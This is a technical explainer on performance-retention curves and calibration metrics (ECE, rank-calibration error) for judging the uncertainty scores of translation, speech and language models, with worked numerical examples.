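# Performance-retention curves for evaluating uncertainty scores of sequence models

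## Generated text, uncertainty scores and how to test them

A performance-retention curve is a plot for testing whether a model's uncertainty scores are useful. An *uncertainty score* is a number attached to one output, higher when the model is less certain of it. The evaluator runs the model on a test set, sorts the outputs by this score, removes the most uncertain ones a few at a time, and plots the average quality of the rest against the fraction kept, called the *retention*. As retention falls, quality rises if the score picks out bad outputs and stays roughly flat if it does no better than chance. Researchers use these curves mostly for systems that generate text, such as machine translation, speech transcription and question answering, and lately for language models that act as agents.

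### How a model produces a sentence

A sequence model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the input $x$ (a German sentence, say) and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some rule picks one, the model appends it, and the loop runs until the pick is an end marker. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the step probabilities:

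$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so long outputs get small probabilities regardless of quality. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.35, while forty give 0.015, even though the model's confidence in each token is the same.

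Two common ways of picking tokens are beam search and sampling. Beam search looks for a whole sentence with high probability. At every step it extends each of a handful of partial sentences and keeps only the best-scoring few. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called the temperature adjusts these probabilities, with values below 1 favouring the most likely tokens and values above 1 making the probabilities more even. Experimenters often exclude the least likely tokens as well. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, samples at temperature 1 from the 20 most likely tokens.

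### Kinds of uncertainty score

The simplest score to compute is the sequence probability with its sign flipped, so that improbable outputs count as uncertain. Because of the shrinkage above, it tends to flag long outputs. The length-normalised form takes the $n$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, which gives 0.9 for both sentences in the example. A milder correction is the "beam score" that Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) used in *Wat zei je?* as a baseline for translation, which divides the log-probability by $((5+n)/6)^{0.6}$. This gives −0.61 and −1.26 for the same two sentences, so the longer one still scores as about twice as uncertain. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that normalising reduces the length effect but doesn't remove it.

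Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, rather than how much it assigns to the tokens it chose. It can be averaged over the steps of an output. However, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and entropy counts this variation as uncertainty. Suppose ten sampled answers to a question about the capital of France all name Paris, in three wordings that occur four, three and three times. Treated as strings, they have an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, which wrongly suggests that the model is very uncertain about the answer. *Semantic entropy* first groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together when a second model classifies each as implying the other, and then takes the entropy over the groups. In this example, all ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero.

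Disagreement among samples can also serve as an uncertainty score, and it requires no access to the model's probabilities. For short answers, the share of samples that give the most common answer can be used as the confidence. Whole sentences rarely match word for word, so Xiao and colleagues measure how much they differ. Their score, BLEUVar, is the average of $(1 - \text{BLEU})^2$ over pairs of generated translations of the same sentence, where BLEU is a similarity between 0 and 1.

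Last, one can ask the model how sure it is. This takes almost no computation, and Lin and colleagues report that models tend to answer with high, round numbers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a variant that asks the model whether its answer is true or false and reads off the probability of the token "True".

These numbers live on quite different scales. A BLEUVar of 0.4 is not a 40% chance of anything.

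### Kinds of quality score

A *quality score* measures how good an output is, usually by comparing it with a reference that a person wrote or approved. BLEU, the long-standing measure in translation, counts the short runs of words that the output and reference share. Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. A lower rate is better. ROUGE is roughly the equivalent of BLEU for summaries, but gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the output. All three measures count words, so they give a good paraphrase a worse score.

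Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network. COMET, which was trained on human ratings, scores translations, and AlignScore rates how well one text supports another. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses COMET for translation, AlignScore for summaries and plain accuracy for multiple-choice questions. The remaining option is to have another language model judge the output. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge must give each answer exactly one label, and one of the labels is "refused".

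A study that marks answers as right or wrong needs a *correctness function*, a procedure for deciding which they are, and this procedure can be complicated. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, accept a short answer if it contains a reference answer verbatim. If it doesn't, they accept it if a fuzzy string match scores above 90 or, failing that, if its word overlap with the reference scores above 50 out of 100. They also added rules for dates, because the standard checks rejected a full date when the reference gave only the year.

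### Testing a score without an answer key

Test sets for translation include human translations, but no test set specifies how uncertain the model should be about each sentence. Whether the model translates a single sentence correctly doesn't show whether its uncertainty was appropriate either. A model guessing between two readings will be right about half the time, and its high uncertainty is not a mistake even when the guess is correct.

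Evaluators test an uncertainty score by checking whether it predicts errors across many outputs. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes uncertainty scores as proxies for the correctness of a response. The test result therefore depends on both the uncertainty score and the quality score used to judge the outputs.

"Predicts errors" can mean two things, though. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of all the answers given 0.6, about 60% should be right. *Ranking quality* is how reliably the score puts worse outputs above better ones in uncertainty, whatever the numbers are. Lamb and colleagues separate the two with a test set of just two answers, one wrong and one right:

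| Confidence in the wrong answer | Confidence in the right answer | Calibrated? | Ranks correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | no | yes |

In the first row, the model is right half the time and reports 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in deciding which answer to drop. In the second row, the model is badly overconfident, but dropping the less confident answer removes the incorrect one. The problem in the first row also occurs with larger sets of answers. As *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out, a model that reports its overall accuracy for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores carry no information about which answers are correct.

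Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions in practice. When Lamb and colleagues tuned the temperature of a Mistral model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the calibration error of one of their confidence measures rose from 0.053 to 0.086, but its ranking improved, with AUROC rising from 0.716 to 0.815. AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one.

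A performance-retention curve depends only on how the score ranks outputs, so squaring a positive score or taking its logarithm leaves the curve unchanged. The curve can therefore be used with log-probabilities and BLEU variances, which are not probabilities of being right. However, a good curve does not show that the score can be read as a probability. Promising that answers scoring above 0.9 are right at least nine times in ten still requires calibration.

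### From the reject option to the retention curve

In 1957, long before text generation, C. K. Chow proposed that a pattern-recognition system should be allowed to decline a case when no category was probable enough. This became known as the *reject option*. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best possible rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections under it. In theory, errors fall steadily as rejections rise. But achieving the optimal trade-off requires knowing the true probability of each category, and real classifiers only estimate it. We therefore have to measure how much a given system gains by rejecting cases.

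Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted the accuracy of classifiers that diagnose cancer from gene activity as the rejection rate rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.2%. They found that the best classifier without rejection need not be the best with it, contrary to what people had generally assumed. In one synthetic data set, a support vector machine led a random forest by about 87% to 85% when both had to answer every case, but the random forest was ahead at 50% rejection. An accuracy-rejection curve reflects both how accurate a classifier is to begin with and how well it identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the crossing shows that a classifier can be better than another at the first and worse at the second.

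The next version came from medical imaging. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening for it means grading very many eye photographs. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used a network to diagnose the photographs and referred the cases with the highest uncertainty scores to a doctor. With 20% of the cases referred, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they referred the same number at random. The random referrals were a control, needed to tell how much of a rise in accuracy came from the uncertainty score.

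Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned this into a public benchmark. The task is to say whether a photograph shows sight-threatening disease, with 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the predicted probability, and the methods under comparison differ in how they arrive at that probability. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. Mean-field variational inference learns a spread for every weight in the network and samples from it. The single network just uses its own output. Accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

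| Method | All cases retained | 70% retained | 50% retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 |
| Single network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

The left-hand column is what makes the rest readable. With nothing referred, all the methods are within about a point of each other, which is roughly the size of the standard errors, so the gaps that open up to the right come from the uncertainty scores. (The absolute figures are less impressive than they look. Only 19.2% of the test images show the disease, so a program that called every eye healthy would score about 81%.)

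Filos and colleagues also tested the same networks on photographs from India, taken with different equipment and of a different population. Monte Carlo dropout still improved, from 78.6% with all images retained to 84.1% with half retained. The single network improved only from 76.5% to 77.5%, barely above the 76.9% for random referral. Their explanation is that a single network's output reflects uncertainty from ambiguity in the image but not from gaps in what the network has learned. Unfamiliar photographs presumably add the second kind of uncertainty.

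Aidan Gomez and Yarin Gal worked on that benchmark, and a year later they and Tim Xiao applied the method to translation. They judged that expected calibration error, a standard check for classifiers, did not apply to sequences. They plotted BLEU on the vertical axis, where the eye study had accuracy, and called the plot a performance versus retention curve.

The curve rises when an uncertainty score ranks outputs well, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A score that gave every translation the same, perfectly accurate chance of being good would be calibrated, but its curve would be flat. Both papers can therefore mislead readers when they say that a "well-calibrated" uncertainty measure will produce a rising curve. Lamb and colleagues say the same in passing, although their own two-answer example shows otherwise.

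The plot now has a confusing number of names. *Accuracy-rejection curve*, *rejection-accuracy curve*, *prediction-rejection curve* and *rejection-precision curve* all put the discarded fraction on the horizontal axis, so they are mirror images of a retention curve. Medical papers call rejection *referral*. Researchers in *selective classification*, meaning classification with a reject option, call retention *coverage* and average error *risk*. They draw a *risk-coverage curve*, which is lower for a better score. When accuracy is the quality score, all of these are the same curve flipped left to right or upside down. The *error-retention curve* is different. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, equate it with a plot that divides the number of errors among retained outputs by the size of the whole test set,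 so its height is not the error rate of the retained outputs.

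## Why expected calibration error does not carry over to generated text

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the standard check of calibration for classifiers. It is the average distance between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The evaluator sorts the test cases into bins of similar confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the cases:

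$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of test cases, $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within it. Take 100 answers to which a model gave one of three confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
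| 0.45 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.68. The difference, 0.11, is smaller than the ECE because slight underconfidence in the top row offsets some of the overconfidence below it. ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, so they don't cancel between bins.

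Expected calibration error works for an image classifier because the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, its prediction is either the right class or not, and the number estimates the chance that the prediction is right. Any of these three conditions can fail for generated text.

### Where generated text breaks the formula

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that calibration requires scores between 0 and 1 that can be read as probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, and entropies have no fixed upper limit. One can rescale any score to this range, for instance by mapping the most uncertain output in the test set to a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain to 1, but the expected calibration error then depends heavily on the mapping. With this mapping, some answer gets a confidence of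 0 even if the model got every answer right.

ECE also requires a count of correct answers, but a translation with a BLEU of 0.4 is neither correct nor incorrect. Evaluators usually set a threshold and count every output that scores above it as correct, so the ECE depends on the threshold they choose.

The confidence and the count must also refer to the same event. Suppose a model writes a translation of twenty tokens and gives each token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the sequence is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. If 80% of such translations are acceptable, ECE measures a gap of 0.68 and the model looks badly underconfident. But 0.12 may be a good estimate of the chance that a human translator would have written exactly these twenty tokens. That is a different event from writing an acceptable translation, because most acceptable translations differ from the reference somewhere.

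Length normalisation brings the number back to 0.9, which is much closer to 80%. But 0.9 is a typical probability for one token, not the model's probability of any event concerning the whole sentence, such as the translation being acceptable. In another twenty-token translation, the model might give 0.999 to nineteen tokens and 0.3 to the one that states the year. The length-normalised probability would then be 0.94, higher than before, although the year is more likely wrong than right according to the model's probabilities. The plain sequence probability, 0.29, is the better guide here.

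Researchers do use the length-normalised number as a confidence. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, study models that fill in masked text in flexible order instead of writing from left to right. They use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence that a solution is right, but note that applying ECE to text is "not straightforward". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, standard decoding gives an ECE of 0.100 when the mean covers all the generated tokens and 0.179 when it covers only the final answer, although the solutions and the verdicts on them are the same. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the ECE is higher with all the tokens (0.665) than with only the final answer (0.615).

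ECE can be calculated for generated text, and a low value means that the scores matched the success rate on that test set. But there is no reason to expect them to still match if the length of the outputs or the kind of task changes. Jiang and Park also caution that a low ECE over all the tokens doesn't show that every sentence of the reasoning is correct.

Paraphrase causes a further mismatch, between the probability of a string and the probability of the answer it expresses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.95, but none of the strings has a probability above 0.5. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, so the gap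 tends to grow with length.

### The GPT-3.5 experiment

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, showed how much these problems matter in practice. They had GPT-3.5 answer the 11,322 questions in the TriviaQA validation set and compared six uncertainty scores: the negative log-probability of the answer, semantic entropy, the model's stated confidence, and three scores computed from a graph that links sampled answers by how strongly they imply one another. They measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that the answer and the reference share in the same order.

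To compute AUROC, Huang and colleagues had to label each answer correct or incorrect, so they applied a threshold to ROUGE-L and then varied it. With thresholds below 0.2, negative log-probability looked worse than the other uncertainty scores. Above 0.8, it was the best of the six, although the model, the answers and the uncertainty scores hadn't changed. Huang and colleagues saw no principled way to choose the threshold. ECE has the same problem because it also requires labeling each answer correct or incorrect.

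The ranges of the scores were just as awkward. Semantic entropy reached values above 100, while two of the graph scores cannot exceed 1. ECE can't take such numbers as they are. (A further complaint of theirs, that several measures partly reflect how accurate the model is, applies to areas under retention curves too.)

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so that ranking is a poor basis for choosing an uncertainty score today. But the instability comes from splitting a graded score into two classes at a threshold, and a better model doesn't remove it.

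### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues proposed a replacement that needs neither a threshold nor a common range. Its principle is that higher uncertainty should go with lower quality on average. Let $U$ be the uncertainty score of an output and $A$ its quality score, and write $\text{reg}(u)$ for the average quality of outputs whose uncertainty is $u$. A score is *rank-calibrated* if $\text{reg}$ falls as $u$ rises. An output among the 10% least uncertain should then also be among the top 10% in expected quality. The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is the average departure from this:

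$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)\bigr) - P_{U'}\bigl(U' \le U\bigr)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

$U'$ is the score of another output drawn at random. The first probability is the share of outputs whose expected quality is at least as good as this one's, and the second is the share that are no more uncertain. The two are equal if expected quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises.

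In practice one doesn't know $\text{reg}$, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with bins that hold equal numbers of outputs. Suppose there are four bins, from least to most uncertain, with average qualities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. For each bin, one counts how many of the other three are at least as good and how many are less uncertain:

| Bin | Average quality | Share of other bins at least as good | Share of other bins less uncertain | Difference |
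|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average difference, 1/6, is the estimated RCE. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, the negative log-probability had an RCE of 0.038, compared with 0.151 for one of the graph scores.

Huang and colleagues proved that when the quality score only marks an output right or wrong, exactly one decreasing function turns a rank-calibrated uncertainty score into a calibrated confidence. Conversely, applying any strictly decreasing function to a calibrated confidence gives a rank-calibrated uncertainty score. But RCE and ECE are unrelated when both are above zero, since for any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

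RCE needs no threshold, but it still depends on the quality score. With Llama 2 chat on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, one graph score had an RCE of 0.065 when a neural similarity measure scored quality and 0.303 when METEOR, a word-matching measure, did (both at temperature 0.6). The ranking of uncertainty scores can also change between data sets. Under ROUGE-L at temperature 1, the negative log-probability had a lower, and so better, RCE than semantic entropy on SQuAD (0.053 against 0.210) but a higher one on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (0.211 against 0.069). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed the statistical behaviour of the estimate in depth and that no human graded the answers.

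RCE also depends only on the order of the bins' average qualities, so it cannot detect how much they differ. Four bins with qualities of 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 have an RCE of zero, the best possible value, and so do four bins with 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding the uncertain outputs would barely raise average quality in the first case but would raise it a great deal in the second. A continuous score unrelated to quality gets a poor RCE of 1/2, but a score that gives every output the same value gets zero, because both probabilities in the definition are then 1. ECE is also zero for a constant score if the constant equals the model's overall accuracy.

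### Versions of ECE that work for text

Xiao and colleagues were right to call ECE "not applicable" to the scores they were testing, but as a statement about all sequence modelling this goes too far. One can restore ECE by choosing a different case to count, with a confidence and an outcome that belong together, and researchers have done this in at least five ways:

| One case | Confidence | Outcome |
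|---|---|---|
| A token | Probability of the token | Does the reference have this token here? |
| A whole translation | BLEU the model expects | BLEU against the reference |
| A judged answer | Probability the model states | Does the judge accept it? |
| A unit of a long output | Token probabilities, rescaled | Does it match the only right value? |
| A meaning | Share of samples with that meaning | Is the most common meaning right? |

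A year before Xiao and colleagues' paper, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) measured token-level ECE for six translation models in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*. They gave each model the source sentence and the first few tokens of the human translation, and treated the choice of the next token as an ordinary classification. Their version of ECE counts every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, not just the top choice. ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%, and five of the six models were overconfident. In the highest confidence bin of the English–Vietnamese model, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. Calibration was worst for the end marker. When one English–German model predicted the end of the sentence with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time.

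ECE can be properly computed for individual tokens, but it then measures only how well calibrated the model is at predicting the next token of a human translation. A token counts as correct only if the human translator used it at that point, so the probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning. The model also predicts each token from the human's preceding text instead of its own, so the measure misses the effect of the model's earlier mistakes. Neither problem arises when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test.

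**Whole translations.** Kumar and Sarawagi also computed an ECE from BLEU scores. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations from the model, scored the model's output against each, and took the average as the output's expected BLEU. If a model is calibrated, outputs with an expected BLEU of 30 should average 30 against the human references. The ECE of expected BLEU was between 2.5 and 7.3 for the five models built on recurrent networks. Recalibrating the token probabilities reduced it in all five, from 7.3 to 0.9 for the English–Vietnamese model.

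The sixth model, a Transformer, scored 98.8 both before and after, even though it had the lowest token-level error. Its 100 samples were nearly identical, so its predicted agreement with the reference was almost perfect. The 98.8 is suspicious, because a model with a BLEU of about 28 should be off by about 72. Near-identical samples are also odd from a model whose token probabilities are roughly right, so the sampling may have been the problem. Even so, a good token-level ECE did not guarantee a good result for sentences. The method also has all the faults of BLEU.

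**Judged answers.** When answers are short enough for a judge to mark right or wrong, it is enough to have the model state a probability. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the model's stated uncertainty had an ECE of 42%. To improve it, they computed an entropy over sampled answers and converted it into a probability by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out answers with known verdicts:

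$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, and $A$ and $B$ are the two fitted numbers. They then trained the model to state the resulting probability, which reduced the ECE to 7.2%. Such a fit can turn almost any score into a probability, given enough labelled answers. However, this is the probability that the judge approves the answer, and the fit may not hold for other kinds of question.

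**Units of long outputs.** A long output may be mostly right, so a single verdict on all of it is uninformative. Amit and colleagues avoid this with tasks that have one right output made of many small parts, such as the product of two matrices or the complement of a DNA sequence. A program can compute the right value of every part, so no judge is needed. They tested more than 50 models on over 50,000 units. Reasoning before answering improved ECE by 60.8% compared with the same models without it, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. They attribute the gain in ECE to higher accuracy. This is plausible, since an overconfident model that gets more answers right has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

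The tasks that provide such clean labels look little like ordinary writing. Amit and colleagues also compare units strictly by position, so if a model drops one letter early in a DNA sequence, most of the remaining letters can be marked wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same answer. To estimate these totals, they sample 50 answers per question and reduce each to a short standard form. The most common form is the model's prediction, and its share of the samples is the confidence. ECE then applies as it would to a classifier whose classes are "Paris", "Rome" and so on. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

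Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the training objective. If a model gave its most likely answer 70% probability on questions of one kind but was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from that answer would lower its training loss. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The explanation predicts miscalibration in two situations, and the experiments found it in both. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident, as that training may use a different objective. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident, since a model can rarely predict in advance which answer its reasoning will reach.

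The underconfidence depends partly on whether one evaluates the most common answer or a single sample. When these models reasoned, the most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 60% of the samples give the right answer, a confidence of 0.6 is too low for the most common answer, but it is exactly the chance that one random sample is right.

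Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, but sampling still works. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, applied a similar method to five of these models and identified a bias in it. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. In ten samples, one answer will usually lead by luck, and the leader's share averages 0.62 rather than 0.50. They correct for this by choosing the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. On most combinations of model and benchmark, this gave a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence. They stress that the share measures agreement, not correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1, and this overconfidence can be detected with ECE only if there are reference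 answers.

All five versions need a single identifiable answer, unit or reference. A page of free prose, with some claims right, some vague and some badly put, provides none of these without much extra processing. In their review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing metrics fail to capture the meaning and structure of longer outputs.

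### What the retention curve gives up

A performance-retention curve avoids all three requirements of ECE. The uncertainty score can be any number, quality can be graded, and the two need not refer to the same event. This is possible because the curve uses only the order of the scores, which stays the same when a strictly increasing function is applied to them. Xiao and colleagues relied on this when they omitted constant factors from their formulas, noting in a footnote that these do not affect the curves.

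For the same reason, even a large calibration error leaves no trace in the curve. Take the 100 answers from the start of this section and change the confidence values without changing their order:

| Confidence in the three groups | ECE | Accuracy, all retained | Accuracy, 80% retained | Accuracy, 50% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.75, 0.95 (original) | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| 0.225, 0.375, 0.475 (halved) | 0.285 | 0.68 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
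| 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.68 | 0.725 | 0.80 |

Jenane and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained models. They compared their method with a variant that rewards the model for a small squared error between its stated probability and the outcome. On GSM8K, which neither version had seen in training, the two ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.669, but their ECEs were 3.2% and 33.3%. Either version would work for discarding the worst answers, but only the better-calibrated one gives probabilities that could be shown to a user.

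The invariance holds only for changes that apply the same increasing function to every output's score. Length normalisation depends on the number of tokens as well as on the probability, so it can reorder outputs and change the curve. Adjusting the token probabilities can too. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, a model gives "It's" a probability of 0.4 and "That's" 0.6 as the first word, then continues with "ok" at 0.91 or "awesome" at 0.6. "It's ok" is the more probable output, at 0.364 to 0.36. If the first-word probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7, their order stays the same, but "That's awesome" is now more probable, at 0.42 to 0.273. Recalibrating a model's token probabilities can therefore change both its outputs and their ranking, while Platt scaling of the finished score with a positive $A$ changes neither.

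Recalibration with bins falls in between, because it replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed there. Amit and colleagues found that this gave the lowest ECE of the methods they tried but harmed ranking. Huang and colleagues found that it improved rank-calibration, for instance lowering the RCE of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.047 under METEOR. These findings are compatible because binning can put groups of outputs into a better order, which lowers RCE, but it erases the order within each group, which AUROC and the retention curve depend on.

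A rising curve doesn't even show that some rescaling would make the score calibrated, which would be the most charitable reading of Xiao and colleagues' "well-calibrated". Rank-calibration guarantees that such a rescaling exists when outputs are either right or wrong, but a curve can rise without rank-calibration. In the RCE example, the four bins have qualities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, from least to most uncertain, so the middle two are in the wrong order. If the bins are discarded one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, average quality still rises at every step, from 0.525 to 0.633, 0.65 and finally 0.8. The curve hides the misordering because each point averages over all the bins still retained.

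## How a performance-retention curve is built

The arithmetic behind a performance-retention curve is simple enough to do by hand for ten translations, but a few seemingly minor choices, such as how to handle tied scores, can change the curve a good deal.

### The algorithm

1. Run the model on every input in the test set and keep one output for each.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for each output, without looking at the reference.
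3. Compute a quality score for each output.
4. Sort the outputs from least to most uncertain.
5. Average the quality of all the outputs. This is the height of the curve at 100% retention.
6. Discard the most uncertain output, average the rest, and repeat until one output is left.
7. Plot each average against the fraction of outputs retained.

Computing the uncertainty score may require extra outputs that users would not see. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) applied the method to programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning. They computed uncertainty from the disagreement among 3 to 10 candidate graphs per sentence, but measured the quality of only the top candidate, since that is the program's actual answer.

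Write $q_{(i)}$ for the quality of the $i$-th most certain of $N$ outputs. When $k$ outputs remain, the height of the curve is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_{(i)}$$

Suppose a model translates ten sentences and the translations, from most to least certain, have quality scores of 90, 80, 85, 40, 75, 70, 60, 30, 50 and 20 out of 100. The uncertainty score ranks the translations roughly by quality, but it places a poor one (40) fourth. At 50% retention, the average quality of the five retained translations is (90 + 80 + 85 + 40 + 75) / 5 = 74.

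| Retention | Quality of the least certain translation retained | Average, sorted by uncertainty | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 20% | 80 | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |
| 30% | 85 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| 40% | 40 | 73.8 | 82.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 75 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| 60% | 70 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 60 |
| 80% | 30 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 60 |
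| 100% | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The *oracle curve* comes from discarding translations in order of their actual quality, worst first. No uncertainty score can beat it at any retention. The example's curve touches it at 30%, where the three translations retained are the three best, and at 90%, where the one discarded is the worst. The order within the retained set doesn't matter.

The *random curve* is the average over all possible orders. A random subset has the same expected quality as the whole set, so the curve is flat at 60. Any single shuffle will deviate from this, especially when few outputs remain. When Xiao and colleagues discarded German–English translations at random, BLEU stayed nearly flat, at 32.06, 31.93 and 32.26 for 20%, 30% and 40% retention.

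When each output is either right or wrong, the oracle curve stays at 100% accuracy until retention exceeds the share of right outputs, then falls. In an example from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), a classifier is wrong on 29% of its cases, so a perfect uncertainty score would allow it to answer the other 71% without error.

### Reading slopes, dips and crossings

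Suppose $k$ outputs remain with an average quality of $A$, and the next to go has quality $q$. Discarding it changes the average by

$$\frac{A - q}{k - 1}$$

The curve therefore rises whenever the discarded output is worse than the current average, even if much worse outputs remain. Dividing by $k-1$ also makes the curve more sensitive to each discard as retention falls. Discarding the translation with a quality of 20, which is 40 points below the average of all ten, raises the average by only 4.4. Discarding the one with a quality of 40 when four remain raises it by 11.3, although that translation is only 33.8 points below the average of the four.

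In the example, the curve dips from 74 to 73.8 between 50% and 40% retention, when a translation with a quality of 75 is removed. The mistake is the model's high confidence in a translation with a quality of 40, which is still in the retained set and lowers the average. When that translation is removed, the curve jumps to 85. A dip followed by a jump at low retention usually means that the model was confident in a bad output.

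Traub and colleagues plotted error instead of quality for an image classifier that made 446 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set, so confident mistakes appear as peaks rather than dips. The four most confident mistakes produce the first four peaks, all below about 27% retention. Many of the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled. Because the reference may be wrong, it is worth checking the outputs behind a dip before attributing it to the uncertainty score.

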